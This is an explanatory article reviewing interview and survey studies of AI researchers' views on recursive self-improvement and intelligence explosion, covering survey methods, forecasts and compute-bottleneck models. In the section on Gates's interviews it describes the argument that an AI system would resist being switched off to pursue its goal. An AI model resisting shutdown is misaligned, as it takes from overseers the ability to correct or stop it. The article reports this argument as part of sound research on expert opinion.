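# Interview studies of AI researchers' views on recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion

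## What the researchers are asked about, and how an interview study works

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a better AI system, which is then better at building the next. When the process compounds into very rapid growth in capability and no longer needs human work, it is usually called an intelligence explosion. Nobody has observed one. Since 2024, three research teams have interviewed groups of 5, 8 and 25 machine-learning researchers about AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do part or all of the research and engineering that improves AI systems. The interviews covered how far this automation could go and what would follow.

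### Good's argument

The underlying idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Humans build a machine that is better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine designs machines better than humans do.
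3. Humans designed it. A better designer can therefore produce something more intelligent than it.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, and the same reasoning applies to it and to its successors.
5. Human intelligence falls far behind, and humans need invent nothing more.

Good left the third and fourth steps mostly implicit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled them out and identified the assumption the argument depends on most. He called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis would fail if, for example, a 10% gain in intelligence yielded only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would keep rising but level off about 21% above where it began.

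Chalmers also showed that the argument doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. It works with any capacity, provided that having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. Chalmers suggested programming ability, and skill at AI research is now another obvious candidate. He was more cautious about dates than Good, who had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, provided that no "defeaters" intervened, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

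### Four claims in one phrase

People who say that AI will improve itself may mean that AI systems help with AI research, that they do all of it, that the gains compound, or that the compounding is fast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) deliberately uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Under this definition, a researcher can expect recursive self-improvement and still think an intelligence explosion very unlikely.

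Few people still seriously dispute that AI systems help with AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's report that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The figure is self-reported, and code is only part of research. Research engineering means writing the code for an experiment, running it and fixing what breaks. Research direction means deciding which experiments are worth running and how to interpret the results, a skill often called research taste. An AI system could do nearly all the engineering while humans still chose all the research questions.

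One measure of progress is the time horizon, which the non-profit METR formalised in 2025. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would take. A system with a two-hour horizon finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only minutes for them. Chan and colleagues put the best systems at hours to days on AI R&D tasks, up from seconds in 2023. Test tasks need an answer that someone can score, so a long horizon is better evidence of engineering ability than of the ability to choose research directions.

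Full automation is a much stronger claim. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the term ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", for systems that could handle the entire development cycle on their own, from formulating the research question to testing and refining the result. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, the study with 25 participants, use the term more loosely, for systems that "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, the most capable models at the time. They use "frontier AI company" to mean only xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who expects ASARA in the looser sense has agreed only that AI will help a good deal. The two senses differ greatly because any work left to humans limits the speed of the whole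 process. If humans must still do a tenth of the work, and nothing else can proceed meanwhile, the process can go at most ten times faster, however fast the machines are.

Whether the gains compound depends on how much each improvement adds to the next one. Ord starts from a standard equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of the AI systems, k is a constant, and the exponent r sets how strongly current capability drives further growth. Capability grows linearly when r = 0, as the square of time when r = ½, and exponentially when r = 1. When r is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Since nothing physical does that, Ord expects the equation to stop describing the real process before then. He also shows that if the growth rate follows A log A instead of a power of A, a case the equation leaves out, capability eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches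 infinity at a finite date.

Compounding can be slow. Its speed depends heavily on what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to get from an improved system to its improved successor. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more, although developers can also keep improving a model after its main training. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. One measure of acceleration is the pace multiplier, which is the time a given amount of AI progress would normally take divided by the time it would take with automated research. If a year of progress took five weeks, the multiplier would be about ten.

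### The main objections

The most familiar objection is that ideas get harder to find. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that economy-wide research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the philosophical case for runaway self-improvement rests on insufficiently supported growth assumptions. There is also some evidence for acceleration. Chan and colleagues report estimates, from historical data on three subfields of AI research, of a quantity closely related to Ord's exponent. Here too, a value above 1 means acceleration, and the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If the value stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Both conditions are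 very uncertain, the data are limited, and some of the paper's authors work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Another objection concerns compute, the processing power needed for AI work. Companies use it to train new models, run finished ones (inference) and test ideas in experiments, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats each of these as a separate possible bottleneck. Experiments are the contested case, since a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might be waiting to use them most of the time. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate how far research labour can replace compute and got opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so software progress could accelerate without more chips. In the second, which accounts for the growing compute demands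 of frontier-scale experiments, they are strong complements, so extra labour alone may not be enough.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, accepts that self-improving systems exist but denies that they typically explode. He argued in the AI Podcast's *François Chollet: Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part makes another part the bottleneck. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, answers that a bottleneck can slow progress a great deal and still leave it fast. Yudkowsky suggested that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, progress might speed up only 50 times, though the 50 is a guess. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed human play at Go after three days of playing against itself, but Go, unlike AI research, has fixed rules and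 an unambiguous winner.

### How an interview study works

AI companies hold much of the evidence that could settle these disputes, and interviewing their employees is one way to get some of it.

Interviewers usually choose people for their knowledge or position, for instance because they have published on automated research. This is called purposive sampling, and it differs from polling, where names are drawn at random so that the sample resembles a population. Many interviewers then ask each participant to suggest others, which is called snowball sampling. An introduction reaches people who would ignore an email from a stranger, but participants tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. Field and colleagues tried to offset this by also asking for names of people who might disagree.

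The interviews are usually semi-structured. The interviewer works through a fixed list of open questions, called the question guide, and can follow up on answers with questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" The shared list makes the interviews roughly comparable, and the follow-up questions bring out participants' reasons. Wording matters a lot, because an interviewer who defines "intelligence explosion" before asking about it will get different answers from one who lets each participant define it.

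Before the questions start, participants hear what the study is for, what will happen to the recording, and that they may skip questions or withdraw. The published report identifies each of them only by a number and a vague job description, such as "professor". Anonymity matters more here than in most interview research, because company employees owe their employers confidentiality and the field is small enough for a distinctive opinion to identify someone. Anonymity helps participants speak candidly, but it means readers cannot check a speaker's track record or tell whether the same person appears in two studies.

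Software or a typist turns the recording into a transcript, and the study team removes identifying details. The team then codes the transcript, which means labelling passages by theme so that the themes can be compared and counted. For example, if a participant says that her experiments wait two days for chips to become available, a coder might label the passage "compute constraint" and later group it with "data constraint" under a broader theme of bottlenecks. The labels can come from a list the team wrote beforehand or, in inductive coding, from reading the transcripts. Both methods require judgement, so two people often code the same transcripts separately and report how often they agree.

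The write-up is organized by theme, with quotations to show the reasoning and often a count of the transcripts in which a theme occurs. The counts are easy to misread. For example, interviewees named data as a limiting factor in five of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews. The other 20 people didn't necessarily think data would be plentiful, since some of them may just not have mentioned it.

### Interviews beside questionnaires, panels and workshops

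Suppose the question is whether a shortage of compute would hold back automated research. Each method gives participants a different task.

| Method | What participants do | Purpose | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured interview | Explain in their own words what limits their experiments now and what automated researchers would change | To learn people's reasons, including ones the interviewer had not thought of | Answers are hard to compare and count |
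| Closed questionnaire | Pick one of several fixed answers, say from "very likely" to "very unlikely" | To learn how opinion divides across a large group | Nobody can tell why respondents chose an answer, or how they read the question |
| Forecasting panel | Give a probability for a dated, checkable outcome and revise it as news comes in | To get numbers that events can later score | The outcome needs a precise definition, which may miss what people care about |
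| Group workshop | Argue the matter out together, often over a shared scenario | To find where a disagreement lies and whether it survives discussion | Senior or confident speakers can sway the rest |

There is a good case for starting with interviews when a subject is this muddled. On a questionnaire, someone who expects better coding assistants and someone who expects companies with no human researchers could both answer yes to "Will AI automate AI research?", whereas an interviewer can ask what they mean. Interviews can't show how many people in the field hold each view, so a questionnaire is better for that.

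### Why ask AI researchers?

AI researchers do the work in question, so they know how much of a week they spend debugging and how much they spend deciding what to try next, which outsiders can only estimate. Those at the leading companies may also use systems that the public has not seen. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use the relevant systems internally, and that a good deal of automation could happen without anyone outside noticing.

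This makes researchers good witnesses on whether AI helps, and reasonable ones on which tasks it can't yet do. They have a much smaller advantage in judging whether the gains will compound, because nobody has worked in a fully automated laboratory, and researchers can't observe the returns to research over many generations of AI systems from their own work.

The researchers also have a stake in the answer. Staff at AI companies stand to gain if investors expect explosive progress, and some of the more sceptical participants told Field and colleagues that this gives the companies an incentive to exaggerate. People who strongly believe in explosive progress are also more likely to take jobs at these companies. Academics can face the opposite pressure. One participant said that anyone who raises such scenarios in academic circles risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

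## Earlier questionnaires and interviews, from 2011

People were asking researchers about self-improving AI more than a decade before AI systems could do much AI research. They mostly asked for dates and probabilities, and several asked how quickly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI.

### Kruel's questions by email

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the LessWrong forum as XiXiDu, began emailing questions to AI researchers and publishing their replies under their names. The respondents in LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* include Nils Nilsson, Pat Hayes, Alan Bundy and Hector Levesque, all known for their work in symbolic AI, which builds programs from explicit logic and rules.

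In LessWrong's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, Kruel first asked researchers by what year they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at "science, mathematics, engineering and programming". The next question was how much harder it would then be, for humans or AIs, to build an AI substantially better than humans at those things. Kruel also asked how likely a human-level AI was to modify itself into a vastly superhuman one within hours, within days or within five years.

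The question about difficulty is probably the most useful of these because it concerns Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the assumption that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing their successors. A researcher's answer to it is more informative about an intelligence explosion than any predicted date for human-level AI.

Kruel reached 37 experts. *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), a summary by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, gives their median dates for human-level AI as 2025 (10% chance), 2035 (50%) and 2070 (90%), counting only respondents who gave all three dates. Most respondents seem to have found it implausible that human-level AI would lead to human extinction.

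Readers of the forum were divided about the exercise. One complaint was that Kruel's email gave busy academics a series of strange-sounding claims without the arguments connecting them, so a researcher might first react to the email rather than the idea. This worry seems fair, because someone who has never thought about self-modifying AI can answer a single email with "very unlikely" without having considered any particular reason. Kruel also published the replies with names attached, which gave respondents some incentive to avoid sounding foolish in front of colleagues.

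### How soon after human-level AI?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a shorter and more systematic questionnaire in 2012 and 2013, which they reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and asked for the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They then asked respondents to assume it would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it was that machine intelligence greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within 2 years and within 30 years.

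They sent the questionnaire to four groups, 549 people in all, and 170 answered. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2040. The follow-up question produced these medians:

| Group | Greatly superhuman within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in the 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 15% | 90% |
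| Members of the Greek AI association | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |
| All respondents | 10% | 75% |

The pooled figure of 75% is weaker evidence than it looks that researchers expected superintelligence within a generation of human-level AI, because 72 of the 170 respondents came from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose participants had chosen to spend several days on the subject, and only 29 came from the list of most-cited authors. Those 29 thought superintelligence in that time was about as likely as not. None of the groups thought a jump within two years likely.

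Müller and Bostrom knew that willingness to answer might skew the results. In their invitation, they urged people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". They also mentioned that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, which may have put off some of the sceptics they were trying to attract.

The question also covers only how much time would pass between two levels of ability, not what would cause the change. A respondent could answer 75% because they expected AI systems to improve their successors, human engineers to carry on as before, or computers to get cheaper. It therefore isn't a question about recursive self-improvement, although a high probability for two years would be hard to explain without it.

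### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, with various collaborators, has since run the largest series of surveys of AI researchers, with four rounds all led by Katja Grace. The people invited have recently published at leading AI venues, so they are active researchers but do not necessarily have a special interest in advanced AI. The first two rounds covered the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and the later two covered six venues. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance, first that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then that every occupation is automated.

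| Fielded | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2140 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. AI Impacts published the December 2024 round about 21 months later, in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on that round, lists 19,874 invitations, 2,052 responses, and 1,580 respondents left after people invited by mistake were removed.

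In a separate 2019 survey, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang and colleagues got answers from 296 researchers, which gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. They also recontacted some of the people who had answered in 2016, which nobody had done before in a forecast of this kind. But they changed many of the questions, including the definition of human-level machine intelligence, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing much of the data with the main series.

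In the main series, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 12 or 13 years earlier in the 14 months to October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in those 14 months. Over the whole series, which spanned only eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

### The intelligence-explosion question

The survey also asks about an intelligence explosion directly. As *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* explains, each participant gets one of three related questions. The most explicit one sets out an argument and asks how likely it is to be broadly correct. It has three steps:

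1. The starting condition is "If AI systems do nearly all research and development".
2. Improvements in AI then accelerate technological progress, including further progress in AI.
3. In less than five years, "this feedback loop could cause technological progress to become" more than ten times faster.

Participants choose one of five bands, from "quite unlikely" (0–20%) to "quite likely" (81–100%). In 2016, 12% said the argument was quite likely to be correct, 17% said likely, 21% gave it about an even chance, 24% said unlikely and 26% said quite unlikely. Using the midpoint of each band gives an average of about 43%, but that average describes few of the respondents well, because about half chose the two lowest bands and more than a quarter chose the two highest.

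The share of respondents in the three upper bands has barely changed, from about half in 2016 to 54% in 2022 and 53% in 2023. When researchers moved their forecast for machines that can do every task more than a decade earlier, they did not become noticeably more convinced that explosive progress would follow. That makes some sense because the argument is about what happens if full automation arrives, and someone can conclude from a new language model that full automation is closer without getting any evidence about what happens after it.

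The other two questions use the same time spans as Müller and Bostrom, 2 years and 30 years. Participants assumed that machines could do every task, and some estimated the probability of a dramatic speed-up in technological improvement, for instance by a factor of ten, within each span. Their median answers in 2022 were 20% for 2 years and 80% for 30 years. Others estimated the chance of machine intelligence vastly better than humans at all professions, and their medians were 10% and 60%, compared with 10% and 50% in 2016.

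The 53% is not the share of researchers who expect an intelligence explosion. It includes everyone who answered "about even", and the argument is only that the feedback loop "could" speed up progress tenfold. A person may be confident that this is possible but doubt that it will happen.

The starting condition creates a different problem because it covers nearly all research and development, in every field, and the outcome is the speed of technology in general. A researcher might think that automated AI research would produce far better AI within a year, but that drug trials and chip factories would still take as long as they do now. That researcher expects an intelligence explosion in software but could still reject the argument, because technology as a whole would not be moving ten times faster.

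### Tasks, occupations and the date of the forecast

The gap between the last two columns of the AI Impacts table is 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in the latest round. There should be no gap, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Employers and regulators taking decades to catch up would not explain it, because the survey asked about feasibility, not adoption.

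Each participant got only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) sets out both definitions, but AI Impacts has not claimed to know why the answers differ so much. One plausible reason is the order of the questions. People in the occupations version first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers, and only then give a date for all occupations. After thinking about specific jobs such as surgery, they may find it harder to imagine machines replacing the last few occupations than people who see only the phrase "every task" do.

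Including AI researchers among the four jobs matters because automating their work would set off the feedback loop. In 2016 the respondents expected their own job to be automated last, decades after the surgeon's and later than 2061, the date the tasks version produced for machines able to do everything. Taken literally, these dates leave very little room for an intelligence explosion, because machines would have learned most other work while humans were still in charge of improving them. The survey didn't ask respondents about this implication, and it is doubtful that many had worked it out.

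The form of the question also affects the answers, though less obviously. Half of the participants get fixed probabilities and supply the years ("When will there be a 50% chance?"). The others get fixed years and supply probabilities ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). Both questions are about the same belief, yet fixed years tend to produce later dates. Hypothetically, a person who names 2045 as the 50% year might say 30% if asked how likely it is by 2045. AI Impacts combines the results from both forms, so its headline date lies between two answers that can't be reconciled from the survey alone.

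Answers about risk also varied with how the question was asked. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction ranged from 38% to 51%.

The method of combining answers also affects the results. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) describes two main steps. Each participant supplies three points, such as the years for 10%, 50% and 90% probability. The analyst fits a smooth curve through these points to estimate that person's probability for every year, then combines all the participants' curves into one. Both steps involve judgement, because many curves can fit three points and there are several reasonable ways to combine the curves.

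If the analyst averages respondents' probability curves, the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. That date doesn't show how much respondents disagree. If half of them were sure of 2035 and half were sure of 2135, the headline date would be 2035, but one more respondent in the late camp would move it to 2135. Real answers are less extreme, but AI Impacts found that individuals disagreed a lot in 2023, and a five-year shift between rounds is small compared with the spread of answers within each round.

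About 10% of the people invited in December 2024 responded. A low response rate doesn't by itself make a sample unrepresentative, and in 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare had responded at similar rates. But they could compare groups only by recorded characteristics, not by opinion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the over-representation of researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential as a possible bias of expert surveys.

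Portfolio reports the survey team's view that staff at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, since these companies publish less and less at the venues from which the team draws its invitees. This weakens the surveys particularly on questions about AI R&D automation, because these staff would see automated research first.

### Gates's interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and the risks of advanced systems. According to the project's site, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to the 2021 NeurIPS or ICML conferences, and added five on outside recommendations. Random selection is unusual in interview research. It makes the group more representative of machine-learning researchers in general than hand-picked experts would be, although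 people could still decline the invitation.

According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates sent cold emails, paid the participants and held a semi-structured interview with each on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes. Of the 97 researchers, 83 let Gates publish anonymised transcripts, so readers can check most of the labels against what people said.

Gates asked whether and when very general AI would arrive, and then put two arguments to the participants. The first, about the alignment problem, was that designers may be unable to specify exactly what they want, so a highly capable system could pursue something slightly different, with bad results. The second, about instrumental incentives, was that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Gates often used the example of an AI chief executive of a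 company.

*Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* reports that about 75% of participants said at some point that humanity would eventually build general AI, and 22% said it never would. The most common reason for "never" was that current progress didn't seem to lead there. Participants were split on both the alignment argument and the argument from instrumental incentives. Those who rejected the alignment argument often said that ordinary development would solve the problem, or that humans have alignment problems with one another too. The usual replies to the argument from instrumental incentives were that designers would not give a system an objective that made it resist shutdown, and that people or other AI systems would be supervising it.

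These replies are more informative than a percentage. Two people might both put the risk at 5%, one because they trust human oversight and the other because they think general AI is impossible. Only the second would have to reconsider if general AI arrived. The replies also show where an argument failed to persuade, so a later interviewer can ask more about that point.

However, Gates was presenting arguments as well as collecting opinions, and the conversations changed some minds. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% of the participants who replied said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Answers given late in such a conversation may be better considered than a reply to Kruel's email, but they are partly a reaction to the interviewer and so don't show what researchers think on their own.

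### Reasons nobody had collected

Recursive self-improvement was not one of Gates's main topics. By the end of 2023, researchers had given thousands of answers on when human-level AI might arrive and several hundred on whether an intelligence explosion would follow, but few explanations for their answers. In the 2016 survey, for example, researchers from Asia expected machines to be able to do every task within about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74. This 44-year gap is far larger than any change between survey rounds in the predicted date for every task. The questionnaire could not show whether the two groups disagreed about algorithms, investment or just the meaning of "every task".

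Newer questionnaires have the same problem. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would be able to improve itself recursively with little human involvement. About 26% said it already could, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. All of them were judging the same AI systems, so part of the disagreement may be about what recursive self-improvement means.

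## March 2024: five researchers imagine a fully automated company

In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies what would speed up or hold back an intelligence explosion. The surveys had covered whether one was likely, but not these factors. The non-profit Forethought published the answers a year later in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). On his forum profile, Leibowich lists forecasting work for Metaculus and Good Judgment, two organisations that collect predictions. Davidson, a senior fellow at Forethought, had already argued that automating much of AI research could make AI improve very quickly.

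### The scenario

The interviewer asked each researcher to imagine that their company had replaced each employee with 30 AI copies. Each copy has the same skills as the person it replaces but thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times (30 × 30) as much research labour as before. The copies can do whatever a person can do with a computer and the internet, including writing code, writing papers and messaging one another.

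Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at the rate of recent years, and the company gets enough extra compute to run all the copies. This is a generous assumption, because a real company would have to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a similar thought experiment by Greenblatt and Lifland, assumes that the AI researchers use a fifth of the company's compute. But giving the copies their own compute isolates how much extra thinking helps when compute for experiments grows as usual.

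The copies are also no smarter than the people they replace, and nothing in the scenario makes them improve. The researchers were therefore estimating the effect of a single large jump in labour. Their answers are evidence about how fast growth would be just after automation, but they provide little evidence about the exponent r in Ord's equation, which determines whether growth keeps accelerating.

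### The questions in order

The interviewer had emailed the scenario beforehand and repeated it at the start, along with a promise of anonymity and an offer to show participants the report before publication. The interviewer then asked five main questions.

1. Pick a big project you have worked on, ideally one that improved AI capabilities and took at least a month. How long would it take in the scenario, and what would stop it from going even faster? For each obstacle, the interviewer asked whether abundant labour could get around it.
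2. Could the copies add a lot of value in other ways, such as by doing the project better?
3. How long would the whole field's leading companies need to make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 and 30 years?
4. How much would each of several measures help to get around the compute bottleneck? The interviewer read out the ones that the participant had not yet mentioned: experiments without bugs, better-designed experiments, smaller experiments wherever possible, and better allocation of staff and chips. The interviewer then asked whether any tasks could bring massive gains without running into a bottleneck.
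5. Do you have any further thoughts?

Starting with a project the researcher remembered was a good idea. Researchers know how they spent their time on a real project and can work out how much of it faster thinking would have saved, but nobody has comparable experience of 30 years of AI progress.

The fourth question could have encouraged higher estimates, since it listed possible gains without a comparable list of obstacles. But the script also has the interviewer ask several times for bottlenecks the participant hasn't mentioned. The interviews weren't entirely independent, since at least one participant heard that most of the others had named compute as a bottleneck. That participant was glad to hear it, because "the vision of a software-only singularity just sounds terrifying".

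### The estimates

Forethought published every researcher's figures in an appendix. The last column below converts them into pace multipliers (normal time divided by time with automation).

| Researcher | Speed-up of one remembered project | Normal progress and time needed in the scenario | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
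| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

The report's summary gives the range as "between 2 and 20 times faster", but the lowest figure is 1.5, from researcher 1's three-year estimate. The 20 comes from researcher 3, who answered about a 60-year period that isn't in the script, and the next-highest figure is 10. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* later quoted the range as "a factor of two to 20" without mentioning that it came from five people.

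Researchers 1, 4 and 5 all answered for both 3 and 10 years, and they disagree about the size of the multiplier and whether it rises or falls over the longer period. It rises from 1.5 to 3 for researcher 1 and also rises for researcher 5, but falls from 10 to about 3 for researcher 4. Researcher 4's answers imply that the first three years of progress take under four months and the next seven take roughly three years, so the multiplier for those seven is only about 2 to 2.6. Researcher 4 attached "very wide bars" to these estimates.

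There are reasons to expect either pattern. Ten years of normal progress includes ten years of growth in compute, but a company that makes the same progress in three years has had only three years of that growth. If compute doubled every year, for example, it would grow about 1,000-fold in ten years but only 8-fold in three, so better algorithms would have to make up a factor of 128. The gap widens over longer periods, which would lower the multiplier. One researcher also expected diminishing returns once the company had made the easiest improvements.

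Another researcher thought a paradigm shift was likely within three to ten years anyway, one comparable to the invention of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it, so the multiplier could be higher over a longer period. The write-up doesn't connect most of the arguments with the numbered estimates, so it's unclear whether this was researcher 1 or 5.

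### Why 900 times the labour might only double the pace

Most of the five named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a change to it or its training is an improvement, and faster thinking doesn't make the chips run faster. One researcher said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

Suppose a hypothetical project takes ten weeks, with five spent waiting for experiments and five spent thinking and writing code. If the copies think and code 900 times faster, that work takes less than an hour, but the experiments still take five weeks. The 900-fold increase in labour therefore only doubles the company's speed.

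If s is the share of project time that can't be sped up, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/900)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents. The speed-up cannot exceed 1/s, however large the 900 becomes.

The figure of 900 also requires 30 copies to divide the work perfectly. If a piece of work has to be done step by step, the extra copies are useless and only the 30-fold thinking speed helps, so 30 replaces 900 in the formula. The table gives the results for illustrative values of s.

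| Share of time that can't be sped up (s) | Speed-up if work divides perfectly (900) | Speed-up if work can't be divided (30) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 7.7 |
| 5% | 19.6 | 12.2 |
| 1% | 90 | 23 |

Under this formula, a multiplier of 1.5 means about two-thirds of the time can't be sped up, and a multiplier of 20 means about 5% can't. Much of the disagreement between researchers 1 and 3 could be about how large that share is.

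Whether the work divides well matters a lot when little time is spent waiting, but makes almost no difference when half the time is. One of the five doubted that it would divide well, because the copies might spend their time reviewing one another's code, and in real organisations adding engineers can slow a project down. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this by raising the increase in staff to a power below 1. They use 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. With an exponent of 0.3, 30 copies would do only about as much work as three perfectly coordinated ones.

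In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI coding agents took between 4 and 13 hours on average to produce a research paper, and experiments took up 67% to 83% of that time. These percentages shouldn't be used as s, because the agents had already made the thinking and writing much faster than a human would, which left experiments with a larger share of the remaining time. The experiment stage also includes some time the agents spent revising experiments. When the projects that needed graphics chips were rerun on much more powerful hardware with a matched budget, the papers' average score didn't improve. So experiments can take up most of the time even when compute isn't what limits the quality of the research.

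### Can thinking replace compute?

The formula's main weakness is that it treats waiting time as fixed. If the copies in the ten-week example could learn the same things from half as much computing, the project would take two and a half weeks instead of five, and the speed-up would be 4 instead of 2.

Economists have a more flexible formula for production with two inputs, which Davidson applied to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

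Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is compute, L is research labour, and α sets the relative importance of compute and labour, which Davidson takes to be equal (α = 0.5). ρ determines how easily labour can replace compute. When ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, adding labour can raise the pace only up to a limit, which is twice today's pace at ρ = −1, about six times at −0.4 and 32 times at −0.2. At ρ = 0 there is no limit.

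Putting 900 times the labour and unchanged compute into this formula gives a multiplier of 2 at ρ = −1, about 5 at −0.4, about 10 at −0.2 and 30 at 0. The first case is the same as the earlier example in which half the time can't be sped up. The headline range of 2 to 20 corresponds to ρ from −1 to about −0.07. The comparison is rough, because the researchers were estimating all AI progress, including progress from growing compute.

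Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would imply a multiplier of about 10 to 30 in the interview scenario. Researcher 3's estimate falls inside that range, and the highest figures from researchers 4 and 5 are at its lower edge. All the others are below it. Estimates for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15 and mostly imply a tighter bottleneck than Davidson expects. He replies that they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and that they measure the effect of having more workers, not faster or cleverer ones. These are good reasons to distrust the estimates, but on their own they don't show that the true value is closer to 0. The conflicting results in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* don't settle the question either.

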